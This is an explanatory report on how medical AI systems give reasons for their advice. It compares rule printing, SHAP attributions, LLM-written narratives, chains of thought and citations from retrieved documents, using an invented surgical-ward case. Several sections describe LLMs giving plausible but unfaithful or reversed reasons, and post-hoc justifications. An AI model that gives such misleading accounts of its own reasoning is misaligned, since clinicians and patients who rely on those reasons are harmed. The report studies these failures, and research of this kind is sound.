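# Interpretability of AI advice in healthcare: giving reasons that clinicians, patients and others can understand

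## What it means for medical AI advice to be interpretable

Hospitals, clinics and patients use a growing range of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that advise on diagnosis and treatment. Software that advises health professionals about particular patients is usually called clinical decision support. Some AI systems output only a number or a label, while others add reasons in ordinary words. Advice is interpretable if it gives plausible reasons for a decision or recommendation in language its reader can understand.

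Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces interest in such reasons to the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules written by hand. A programmer could explain a result by printing the rule that produced it. A modern system learns patterns from data, often in a form that nobody can read, so its reasons have to be found another way.

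### An invented case

In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At 4 a.m. a model estimates from her electronic record that she has a 34% risk of needing intensive care within the next 24 hours, compared with a baseline of 10% for that ward. The software advises an urgent review, and a nurse has to decide whether to wake the doctor on call. The record shows that the patient's breathing rate has risen from 16 to 26 breaths a minute since midnight, that her blood pressure has fallen slightly, and that somebody took blood for tests at 3 a.m.

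Which reason for the advice is useful depends on who receives it. "The score passed the alert threshold" is true, but the nurse already knew that from the alert. A printout of every weight in the model would be more complete, and an engineer might want it, but nobody on the ward could use it at that hour. The nurse could check a reason such as "Her breathing rate has gone from 16 to 26 since midnight" at the bedside. The patient, if she is awake, may mostly want to know whether she is in danger and what happens next.

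Whether advice is interpretable depends on who needs to understand it, and Broniatowski asks designers, "explainable or interpretable for whom?" People with an interest in the advice include clinicians, patients, carers, hospital managers, insurers, regulators and the system's developers, and they need different things from a reason.

### Two senses of one word

Researchers use "interpretability" in two senses. A system can be called interpretable because it gives people reasons they can understand, or because people can understand how it computes its output from the inputs. A system can be interpretable in one sense but not the other. For example, a chatbot can write a clear paragraph about a diagnosis even if people can't make sense of the billions of numbers used to produce it. A short formula may be easy to follow for anyone who knows school algebra, but still not explain the advice in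 words a patient could use.

Broniatowski uses a medical example to show how much an explanation of a model's output can differ from an interpretation of it. A simple statistical model estimates that a patient with a sore throat and a cough has a 5–10% chance of a bacterial illness, and the system recommends against antibiotics. In Broniatowski's terms, an explanation would be to list the model's coefficients and the patient's values (such as whether the patient has a fever or swollen tonsils), multiply each pair, and add up the products to show that the total corresponds to 5–10%. An interpretation would be to tell the physician that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, that they could cause uncomfortable side effects, and that unnecessary use could harm other people by promoting resistance.

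Most physicians would presumably prefer the plain reasons, but those reasons contain almost no information about the model. They are reasons not to prescribe antibiotics to someone at low risk, and they would be the same whichever symptoms had produced a low risk estimate.

Broniatowski wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose later guidance uses the same terms. In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a framework for managing the risks of AI, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, or "how" it reached a decision. Interpretability concerns "why" it reached that decision and what the output means to the user.

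Other sources use "explainability" and "interpretability" the opposite way round from NIST. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) use explainability to mean giving explanations that physicians can understand, and interpretability to mean how clear the model's inner workings are. *Responsible AI in healthcare*, from the device manufacturer GE HealthCare, uses the words the same way. In its example, a radiologist doesn't need every algorithmic detail of a diagnostic tool (interpretability) but does need to know why the tool flagged something in a particular scan (explainability).

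Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022), in *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, found that some scholars treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms, some treat interpretability as the broader term, and some treat it as part of explainability. They propose that explaining is what one party does and interpretability is the comprehension that the other party reaches as a result. Practitioners, at least those who work on language software, lean towards the technical sense. In 10 of the 15 interviews behind *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), interpretability meant understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any specific output. In October 2026, Zhong still described the terminology as inconsistent in *GFGE*.

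Because respectable definitions of "interpretable" differ, a hospital that asks a supplier for an interpretable model could receive either a formula that its statisticians can inspect or a black box with a well-written explanation attached.

From here on, this report uses separate terms for the two senses of interpretability. *Interpretability of advice* means, as defined at the start, giving plausible reasons in language the reader can understand. *Technical interpretability* means methods that examine a model's internal computation to find out how it produced an output. A system's *stated reasons* are the explanation it gives the reader in words.

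The first definition, interpretability of advice, requires only that people can understand the explanation. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) sets a stricter standard, calling a system explainable only if its explanation is also true to the model. A system can therefore meet the first definition while giving reasons that had nothing to do with its output.

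### Plausible, faithful and correct

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard terms for this gap. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. The paper's example of plausibility without faithfulness is a system with an added component that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Its explanations will sound right because of this training, but nothing in the training ties them to the model's decision.

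Medical explanations need a third property, explanation correctness, which means that the medical facts in them are true, whatever led the model to its output. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) point out in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that a language model's reasoning can look plausible and be factually wrong.

The ward example can illustrate each property separately. Suppose that two entries in the woman's record, her breathing rate and the 3 a.m. time stamp on her blood test, account for nearly all of the rise from 10% to 34%, and that her temperature, blood pressure and age make no difference. Doctors tend to order night-time blood tests for patients who already worry them, so in the records the model learned from, a night-time test often came before a transfer to intensive care.

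| Stated reason for the 34% | Plausible? | Faithful? | Medically correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Her temperature is normal, which rules out a serious infection, so a clot on the lung is likely." | Yes, to a relative or a new member of staff | No | No: serious infection can occur without fever |
| "She had blood taken at 3 a.m., and having blood taken at night makes patients deteriorate." | No | Yes, as far as it goes: the time stamp did raise the figure | No |
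| "Kidney function tends to decline with age." | No: nobody would wake a doctor for it | No | Yes |
| "Her breathing rate has risen sharply since midnight, which can be an early sign of deterioration." | Yes | Yes, as far as it goes | Yes |

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Each of those two reasons is faithful only "as far as it goes", because it names one of the entries that mattered and omits the other. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that some loss is unavoidable, since an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning, and that researchers should ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful instead of looking for a perfect one. Better wording would also greatly improve the entry about the blood test. "Staff ordered a blood test at 3 a.m., which they tend to do for patients they are already worried about" is faithful, correct and quite convincing. From it, the doctor would also learn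 that part of the 34% reflects the staff's own worry about the patient.

A reason can be plausible and medically correct but unfaithful to how the model produced its estimate. Suppose the reason given for a patient's risk estimate is "Her blood pressure has slipped, and a falling pressure can be a sign of shock." Both claims are true, but her blood pressure played no part in the estimate. If the team gives fluids and her pressure recovers, they will reasonably expect the estimate to fall, but it will not. They may also come away with a wrong idea of what the model responds to and apply it to the next patient. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that fluent but causally empty explanations may encourage unsafe generalisations of this kind. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case when people take it for the model's real reasoning. Their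 example is a judge reading a prediction of reoffending, but clinicians on a ward at night are in a similar position.

Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it carefully. Clinicians can judge whether a reason convinces them and check its medical content against what they know, but faithfulness depends on how the model reached its advice. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility, because people who could see that it was unfaithful would already have to understand the model and so would not need the explanation. Rizzo (2025), writing about biomedicine, likewise holds that user studies can assess plausibility but not faithfulness.

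Whether the advice is right is a further, separate question. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) note that a correct medical answer can rest on spurious reasoning and that a wrong one can come with a persuasive rationale. If the model's percentages are accurate, about 34 of every 100 patients with the woman's score will need intensive care within a day. Whether or not she turns out to be one of them, her outcome alone cannot confirm or refute the reason the nurse read.

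Papers also use these terms inconsistently, so the same word may refer to different tests. Markus and colleagues call an explanation "correct" when it is truthful to the model. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) instead measures "faithfulness to medical consensus", which is close to explanation correctness. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) separates "causal validity" (does the highlighted feature change the prediction?) from "causability" (does the explanation help a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding?). Causal validity is a test of faithfulness. Causability combines plausibility with correctness, because its criteria are expert agreement and established clinical standards. The paper adds that a model can satisfy one without the other and that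 clinical trust requires both.

### Risk models, image classifiers and language models

How hard it is to obtain a faithful reason depends a good deal on the kind of system. The model in the ward case is a risk model on patient records. Its inputs are entries such as age, breathing rate and laboratory results, and its output is a probability. In one of the simplest versions, logistic regression, the software multiplies each input *x* by a weight *b* learned from past patients and adds the results to a constant. The sum is the natural logarithm of the odds:

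ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

The sum is about −2.20 for a patient at the ward's 10% and about −0.66 for the woman at 34%. Her record has therefore added roughly 1.5 to the sum, which multiplies the odds by about 4.6, and a faithful reason is an account of where that 1.5 came from. *Before the Clinic* (2025) frames the clinician's question about a similar case, a mortality score in intensive care, as which patient characteristics drove the estimate. Many risk models are far more complicated than a single sum, but their inputs at least have names that a clinician recognises, which provide some of the words needed to give a reason.

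An image classifier lacks that advantage. It takes in an X-ray, scan or microscope slide as a grid of pixel values and outputs a label such as "fracture" or a tumour grade. Barbosa and colleagues describe commercial products that draw a box around a suspected fracture and name its type. The usual explanation is a saliency map, an overlay that marks the regions that most influenced the prediction. Innani and colleagues contrast two such maps for a prediction of high-grade prostate cancer. One highlights sieve-like glands, a pattern that pathologists associate with the disease, and the other highlights the edge of the slide. Researchers can check whether a highlighted region mattered by covering it and running the model again. Even a map that passes this check shows only which regions influenced the prediction, so a person or other software still has to explain what is in them and why it bears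 on the diagnosis.

Large language models (LLMs) are trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and many now accept images as well. When asked about symptoms, an LLM can give a diagnosis with a paragraph of justification, often along with a chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before or together with its answer. Hospitals have begun to use LLMs in diagnosis, though Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the most widespread medical use is by patients who consult a general chatbot on their own. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the plausibility of LLM explanations to training on a broad range of human writing and then on human feedback, neither of which guarantees that the explanations are faithful.

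Developers also combine these systems. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) studies a system in which a model predicts the course of dementia, a separate method calculates how much each input contributed to the prediction, and an LLM turns those figures into prose. In the invented ward, a risk model could similarly produce the 34% and an LLM could write the sentence that the nurse reads at 4 a.m.

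## How an AI system produces reasons in words

An AI system could have produced the sentence that the nurse reads at 4 a.m. in several different ways. Older medical programs printed the rules they had applied. With a modern risk model, software can calculate how much each entry in the record changed the estimate and then put the figures into words. An LLM can write the reasons itself, or it can search guidelines and papers first and cite what it finds. Any of these methods could produce "Her lactate is raised, which can be an early sign of deterioration", and the nurse could not tell from the wording which method was used.

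### Printing the rules

MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. Its medical knowledge consisted largely of if–then rules collected from specialists. Scott, Clancey and colleagues give one such rule in *Methods for Generating Explanations*: if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 on MYCIN's certainty scale) that it is *Neisseria*.

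The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that drew conclusions about identity and checked their conditions. Checking those conditions often created further goals. When the program needed a fact that only the doctor could supply, it displayed a question on the screen. It also built a "history tree", a record of each goal, the rules it had tried, and whether each rule had succeeded or failed.

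A doctor who wondered why the program was asking a question could type WHY. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues print, the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Typing WHY brings up the rule that needs the answer. The organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, so if the patient did not catch it in hospital, it probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes many gut species. A second WHY moves one level up the tree, to the rule that uses the family to work out the exact organism. Typing HOW moves down the tree, to show how the program established a fact. When the doctor asks how it established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, the program prints the number of the rule and its certainty. When the doctor asks about the Gram stain, it prints "You said so". The program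 could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion, by finding the rules that would have led to it and showing what had blocked them.

The developers assembled every rule from about 60 building blocks, each paired with an English phrase containing blanks. Simple software could therefore translate any rule into English, including rules added later, by filling in the blanks.

These explanations were about as faithful as an explanation can be, because the text was a translation of the rule the program had just used. But they gave no reason for the rule itself. A doctor could not find out from the program why catching an infection outside hospital points towards gut bacteria, because the program contained no account of the link. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* describes such rules as condensed versions of underlying disease models, and concludes that only this deeper knowledge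 can support the rules.

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, objected that most explanations from expert systems were little more than a trace of detailed steps, which helped the engineers who maintained a system far more than the people who used it. They proposed treating explanation as a separate problem, in which a second process takes the conclusion and works out a new, more readable line of reasoning that leads to it.

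Suppose a program diagnoses a urinary infection by working through 40 rules, most of which eliminate other sources of fever. A reconstructed explanation might mention only cloudy urine, pain and a positive culture. Most doctors would find that much easier to follow, and all of it could be true of the patient even if the program never used the pain. Reconstruction gives up some faithfulness to the program's reasoning to make the explanation more plausible. Wick and Thompson did this deliberately, and later designers have often done it less openly.

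AI systems still use rules, but the rules no longer always come from specialists. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a model that predicts arm lymphedema, a swelling that can follow radiotherapy for breast cancer. An algorithm extracts 301 rules from a set of neural networks, choosing conditions by how closely each rule matches the networks' classifications. Each rule is a string of numerical conditions, and the researchers concede that doctors and patients might not fully understand them.

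Their remedy is to group the inputs into factors clinicians would recognise, such as smoking or type of radiotherapy, and to score each factor by how widely it occurs in the rules that apply to a patient. Body mass index scored highest across all 301 rules, which fits what clinicians already know about the condition. In a small comparison, people tended to find the grouped factors more interpretable and useful than the raw rules.

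However, the score does not show whether a factor raises or lowers the risk, and a factor that appears in many rules may change the estimate only slightly. The published formula can also rank factors oddly. With seven rules of equal length and weight, a factor that appears in one rule scores higher than a factor that appears in three.

### Calculating each input's contribution

Most modern risk models have no rules that a system could print as reasons. Software can instead calculate feature attributions, which are numbers showing how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) as the dominant method. SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members, treating the inputs as the members and the prediction as the winnings.

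Let *N* be the set of all *n* inputs, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in some group *S*. The contribution of input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ], summed over every group *S* that leaves out *i*

The last bracket is the change in the prediction when *i* is added to the group. The fraction in front is a weight, equal to the chance that exactly the members of *S* would come before *i* if the inputs were added one at a time in random order. A Shapley value is therefore the average change in the prediction from adding an input, over every possible order.

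Two inputs are enough to do the whole calculation by hand. Imagine a much simpler model for the same ward than the one in the earlier case. It uses only two facts: whether the patient's blood pressure is low, and whether her lactate is raised. (Lactate is a substance that can build up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.)

| Raised lactate | Low blood pressure | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
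| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | 22% |
| No | Yes | 16% |
| Yes | Yes | 34% |

The woman has both, so the model's estimate for her is 34%. If lactate is added first, it raises the estimate by 12 percentage points, from 10% to 22%. If it is added second, it raises the estimate by 18 points, from 16% to 34%. The average is 15 points. Low blood pressure adds 6 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, for an average of 9. The two averages sum to 24 points, the gap between 10% and 34%. Shapley values always add up in this way, however many inputs there are.

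However, these scores do not show that the two findings interact. Separately, the findings add 12 and 6 points, which makes 18, but together they add 24. The extra 6 points arise only when a patient has both, and the formula splits them evenly. A different model could give 25% for raised lactate alone, 19% for low blood pressure alone and 34% for both. It would produce the same scores of 15 and 9, although its two inputs do not interact. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar warn in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare* that features often act in combination and that importance scores do not directly provide this information.

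The table shows that the estimate would be 16%, a fall of 18 points, if the patient's lactate were normal. The doctor could not tell this from the figure of 15 points. "With a normal lactate, the estimate would have been 16%" is a counterfactual explanation, which Imrie and colleagues class separately from feature importance. It still describes only the model, so the patient might be no safer if staff lowered her lactate without treating its cause.

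A real model can have many inputs, and the number of groups doubles with each one, so 20 inputs give over a million. Software therefore relies on shortcuts such as TreeSHAP, an efficient version for models built from decision trees. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so the software substitutes values, typically from other patients. The contributions depend on which patients it uses. For example, a lactate level that is unusual among surgical patients might be typical in intensive care.

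Many tools calculate contributions to the log odds instead of the percentage. On that scale, the woman's lactate contributes 0.96 and her blood pressure 0.57, which add up to the rise of about 1.5 calculated earlier for a move from 10% to 34%. Someone who doesn't know the scale could misreport 0.96 as 96 percentage points. The interaction between the two findings also almost disappears on the log-odds scale, because raised lactate multiplies the odds by about 2.5 in a patient with normal blood pressure and by about 2.7 in a patient with low blood pressure. Whether the findings "compound each other" therefore depends partly on the scale.

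### Turning the numbers into a sentence

The simplest way to put attributions into words is a template, a fixed sentence with blanks. It might produce "The estimated risk is 34%, compared with 10% for a patient with neither finding. Raised lactate added 15 points and low blood pressure added 9." If the programmer has labelled the inputs correctly and knows the unit, the figures will always be right.

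Errors usually come from the template's fixed wording. A template that reads "This patient is at risk because of …" makes a causal claim about every patient. That claim may be acceptable when the input is lactate. But in the earlier ward case, where the time stamp on a blood test had raised the risk figure, the template would say that the woman was at risk because of a blood test at 3 a.m. A template also does not explain inputs that need explaining, and it will report contributions too small to matter unless somebody sets a minimum size.

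An LLM writes more freely. Van den Bulck and colleagues distinguish descriptions, which restate the scores in prose, from narratives, which link the inputs to the outcome through cause and effect. To get a narrative, they gave each LLM a description of the data, an explanation of SHAP values, the person's details and averages for comparison, the predicted probability, and the three inputs with the largest contributions. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had an LLM read the explanation chart as an image instead of using a table. In their experiment with 128 people, adding the text raised participants' ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26, on five-point scales. Those ratings measure participants' impressions, so they can rise whether or not the text is accurate.

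For the woman on the ward, an LLM might write: "Her estimated risk is 34%, well above the usual 10%. The main reason is her raised lactate, which shows that her tissues are short of oxygen because her blood pressure has fallen." This reads better than the template. The percentages and the ranking come from the calculation, but the explanation of the lactate does not. Low blood pressure can raise lactate, but so can other problems, including a section of bowel losing its blood supply. The model's four percentages don't indicate which cause is more likely. Two days after a bowel operation, a surgeon would want to rule out the bowel problem, and a doctor who mistook the LLM's guess for a finding might be slower to check for this.

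Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Enhance Machine Learning Interpretability and Predictive Performance*, built this kind of pipeline using records of 42,464 visits to an emergency department in the southern United States by adults with mental health conditions. A risk model predicted whether each patient would return within 30 days, and SHAP calculated how much each factor contributed to the prediction. Software then looked up statistics for the whole group, the ranges in which each factor mattered, and the patient's own details. An LLM combined all this into a short account for the clinician.

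Two experts compared 100 randomly chosen explanations with the records, the reference material and the SHAP values. They found one mistake, a 92 that should have been 93. This is an excellent result, but only for the translation step. The risk models identified only about a third of the patients who did return, so a clinician could receive an accurate explanation of a poor prediction. Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether the explanations affected clinicians' decisions or trust.

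Other researchers have found many more errors. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, checked 100 narratives that the LLM DeepSeek-V3 had written, each about the four most important inputs to a prediction. They checked whether each narrative gave the right value for each input, the right direction of its effect and the right order of importance. Thirty-one had at least one error, including 5 of the 20 about diabetes and 8 of the 20 about stroke. The team had deliberately picked the worst of four runs, to leave room for improvement. Most individual details were correct (99% of values, 96% of directions and 90% of ranks), but each narrative had twelve of them, so the chance of at least one error was much higher.

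Van den Bulck and colleagues ran the same three checks on five LLMs in November 2026. Their data concerned loans, jobs and education, not health. Each LLM wrote 400 narratives, and each narrative covered three inputs.

| LLM | Values correct | Directions correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
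| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

The more expensive models did better, and all five were older or smaller than the strongest models then available, so the best current figures are probably higher. But hospitals may well choose small models because they are cheap and can run on a hospital's own computers.

The mistakes were systematic. The most common was a "plausible falsehood", the team's term for a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attributions. In one dataset, the model used one to five years of work experience as evidence that an employee would stay. GPT-4o mini described the opposite effect in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it associated longer experience with loyalty. Women in that dataset were about twice as likely as men to have one to five years of experience, so the LLM gave the right direction for the most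 important input for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

He and Martens saw the same tendency. When a model counted a lack of family support in a student's favour, the LLM described it as a drawback. Such reversals are a problem in medical explanations. Suppose the ward's model had learned that fever *lowers* the risk of intensive care, because staff treat feverish patients early. A doctor would badly want to know that, but an LLM would be likely to say that fever raises the risk.

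LLMs can also invent a reason when they have none to report. In a third of the student cases, all three of the main inputs pointed towards passing, but the decision still went against the student because the threshold was low. Two of the LLMs presented strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that their record showed past difficulties. A hospital alert with a low threshold would create the same situation. Three LLMs also sometimes mentioned a student's health, although the prompt stated that the model had not used it. An LLM that sees a whole medical record has far more unused facts that it could wrongly cite as reasons.

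Checking a narrative against the SHAP table helps a good deal. In the system that He and Martens built, one LLM extracts each claimed value, direction and rank from the narrative. An ordinary program compares these with the table, and the LLM that wrote the narrative revises it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of faulty narratives fell from 30 to 3 after two revisions. Using an ordinary program for the comparison makes sense because *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites evidence that LLMs acting as judges match people on broad qualities but are weaker at verifying numbers.

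The team also tried adding an LLM that suggested how to make the prose flow better. With this LLM added, 28 narratives were still faulty at the end. It sometimes suggested grouping similar inputs, which spoiled the ranking, or reversing an effect so that the story made more sense.

All these figures measure agreement between a narrative and a table of attributions. He and Martens state that they assume the table is faithful to the model. If it is not, even a narrative that matches the table exactly will repeat the table's errors.

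### Reasons an LLM gives for its own answer

With attributions, a separate model makes the prediction and the LLM only describes it. When a doctor pastes the woman's notes into a chatbot and asks what is wrong with her, the same LLM supplies both the diagnosis and the reasons, and the doctor has no table of attributions to check the reasons against.

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It therefore matters a great deal whether the reasons or the answer come first. Let *q* be the question, *r* the reasons and *a* the answer. If the reasons come first, the probability of the whole reply is:

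P(*r*, *a* | *q*) = P(*r* | *q*) × P(*a* | *q*, *r*)

If the answer comes first, it is:

P(*a*, *r* | *q*) = P(*a* | *q*) × P(*r* | *q*, *a*)

In the first formula, the written reasons are part of the input the model uses to produce the answer. In the second, the model produces the answer before it writes the reasons, so the answer does not depend on them.

The first kind of text is a chain of thought. Users can ask for one by telling the model to reason step by step, and developers now train many models to reason at length before they reply. Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025), in *From Explainability to Action*, describe its use in mental health screening, where the model can reason from the emotional tone of a patient's words to possible causes, much as a clinician would. In their view, this makes the model's logical path "transparent by design".

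That goes too far, because the formula shows only that the chain *can* influence the answer. The model still has the question to work from, and its answer might be nearly the same whatever the chain contained. Suppose a consultant has written "?PE" in the woman's notes, meaning a suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot on the lung. An LLM might write four steps about her breathing rate and recent surgery and then answer "pulmonary embolism", when "?PE" alone would have been enough to produce that answer. Kandala and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems later in the same paper, noting that LLM explanations may not represent the model's true reasoning. Researchers can investigate this by removing or altering steps to see whether the answer changes.

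A justification that the doctor asks for after the diagnosis is weaker evidence of how the LLM reached it. Suppose the doctor reads "pulmonary embolism" and types "Why?" The LLM has already given that diagnosis in the conversation, so the most likely continuation is a case for it. If its first reply had been "sepsis", it would have used the same notes to argue for sepsis, since a fast breathing rate and a falling blood pressure soon after bowel surgery fit both. If the doctor inserted a diagnosis that the LLM never made and asked for the reasoning behind it, the LLM would often write an equally fluent paragraph. A later justification may still be right, because the LLM can draw on internal values that it calculated while reading the notes, but nothing in the process requires it to report them.

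A reader can easily miss that an LLM wrote its reasons after its answer, because both can appear on the screen together without a follow-up question. Many clinical applications have an LLM fill in a form with a field for the diagnosis and, below it, a field for the rationale. The LLM fills in the form from top to bottom, so unless it has already reasoned elsewhere, it settles on the diagnosis before it writes the rationale. Putting the rationale field first would at least let the reasons influence the diagnosis.

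Many products hide the chain of thought and display a summary, which another model may have written. The full text can run to thousands of words, with false starts and repetition, so few clinicians would want to read it during a shift. But a summary can have the same faults as a narrative about SHAP values, and users usually cannot compare it with the original. Suppose that, in the hidden text, the model dismisses a bowel leak because the woman's notes do not mention abdominal pain. The summary reads: "Considered infection and clot. Clot more likely, given breathing rate and recent surgery." It leaves out the bowel leak and the reason for dismissing it. A surgeon who knew that the woman was on strong painkillers, which can mask pain, would have seen that the dismissal was unsafe.

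Developers can also train a model on reasons that clinicians wrote. They collect cases, each with a diagnosis and a doctor's written rationale, and adjust the model to reduce a quantity called the loss:

Loss = − Σ log P(*w*ₜ | case, diagnosis, *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁), summed over the words *w*ₜ of the doctor's rationale

The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the words the doctor used. A model trained this way learns the right vocabulary, which findings doctors think worth mentioning and the length they prefer, and its medical content may well improve. However, the loss has no term for how the model reached its own diagnosis. Jacovi and Goldberg gave a similar arrangement as their example of plausibility without faithfulness.

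The model will also pick up doctors' habits. If many of the rationales routinely include "no red flags", it will tend to write the same, even when nobody has recorded whether the patient had any. Developers can instead put the rationale before the diagnosis in the same training cases. A model trained in that order writes its reasons first, so its diagnosis can depend on them.

### Attaching evidence from guidelines and papers

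An LLM that writes from what it learned in training sometimes makes things up, which researchers call hallucination. Kandala and colleagues regard invented clinical justifications as a critical safety failure. They want developers to use retrieval-augmented generation to tie every explanation to guidelines or the patient's record. In this method, the system searches a collection of documents and the LLM writes its answer from the results.

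The preparation happens before anybody asks a question. Developers split the documents into passages, often of a few hundred words, and a model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and commonly ranks the passages by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

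similarity(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖)

Here **q** is the question's vector and **d** is a passage's vector. The software pastes the highest-ranking passages into the LLM's prompt, each with a label. It instructs the LLM to answer from these passages and to put the right label after each claim. The software then turns the labels into links that the reader can open.

Suppose the hospital's guideline contains this invented sentence: "Adults with suspected infection and a lactate above 2 mmol/L need a senior review within one hour." The search finds it, and the LLM writes that the woman's raised lactate indicates sepsis and that she should move to intensive care, with a link to the guideline. The guideline supports neither claim, even though the link works and the guideline is current and on the right subject. The sentence applies when someone already suspects infection,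 and it requires a senior review, not a transfer.

Several steps can produce this kind of failure. The similarity score measures whether a passage is on the same subject as the question, not whether it supports a particular answer, so a passage that advises against a drug can rank as highly as one that recommends it. The search may return a guideline for children or an outdated edition. Splitting a document into passages can separate a recommendation from the exception in the next paragraph. The LLM may also write a claim from its general knowledge and attach whichever label seems closest, or put one citation after a sentence that contains three claims. A chatbot that answers without searching can invent the reference as well.

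People make such mistakes too. Kandala and colleagues mistakenly cite Ahmed and colleagues' pipeline as a way to assess suicide risk from clinical notes. The pipeline does use an LLM to turn SHAP values into a narrative about psychiatric patients, but it predicts return visits to an emergency department. A reader who checked only that the reference existed and concerned mental health would not have noticed the error.

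A citation that fully supports a claim shows that the claim is medically sound, but not that the system used the source to produce its advice. Some systems write the answer first and then search for passages that agree with it. These citations may help readers check the medical claims, but the system did not base its advice on them.

Developers increasingly combine retrieval with attributions. In *NEURON* (2026), an LLM wrote clinical narratives from SHAP values and retrieved text. Across 30 runs, the narratives covered about 94% of the total attribution. They scored 0.79 for helping people make sense of a prediction, against 0.27 for the SHAP values alone. Coverage is a limited measure, since a narrative can mention the right inputs and still get the direction of their effects wrong.

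Combining the two also makes it harder to see where each statement came from. For the woman on the ward, such a system might write: "Raised lactate added 15 points to the estimate. In patients with infection, raised lactate goes with higher mortality." The first sentence describes the model's calculation, and the second reports a medical finding from a paper. An LLM may merge them into one smoother sentence: "The main reason for the estimate is her raised lactate, which goes with higher mortality in patients with infection." A doctor could reasonably conclude that the model had taken infection into account, even though its only inputs were lactate and blood pressure.

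## Rewording the same reasons for different readers

A reason that helps a nurse may be of no use to the patient or to the company that built the model. HealthExec's *Healthcare AI players advised to see explainability as ‘tailored interpretability’* reports a 2020 talk in which Mihaela van der Schaar, a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, said that a clinician may ask why a patient received a certain treatment, while a researcher wants a hypothesis to test and the patient wants to know how to recover quickly. The facts behind the advice are the same for every reader, but the choice of facts, the wording and the amount of detail may need to change.

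### What each reader does with a reason

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, classify readers by why they want a reason and when they need it. Clinicians need it when they are deciding whether to act on advice about one patient, so a reason they can check is more useful to them than a complete one. They also have information that the model lacks, such as a biopsy result or how ill the patient looks. When that information conflicts with the advice, it helps them to know what would have changed the prediction.

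Patients rarely use the software, but they bear the consequences of its advice, so they need to understand that advice well enough to accept, refuse or challenge a treatment.

A regulator has to decide, usually before the product reaches any hospital, whether it is safe for everyone it will affect. For that decision, it helps more to know what influences the model overall than why it made one prediction, as an example from McDermid and colleagues shows. They trained two neural networks on intensive care records to predict whether a patient would be ready to start coming off a ventilator within the next hour. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%, but feature attributions showed that age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence on the first, while age and gender had more influence on the second. The first also relied more on facts a clinician would normally consider,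 such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The accuracy figures alone would not have alerted a regulator to these differences. McDermid and colleagues caution, however, that a model can ignore gender and still be biased.

Developers would use the same comparison to look for faults. On the surgical ward, they would want to know that the time stamp on a blood test had raised the woman's estimate, because a model that depends on staff habits may fail when those habits change.

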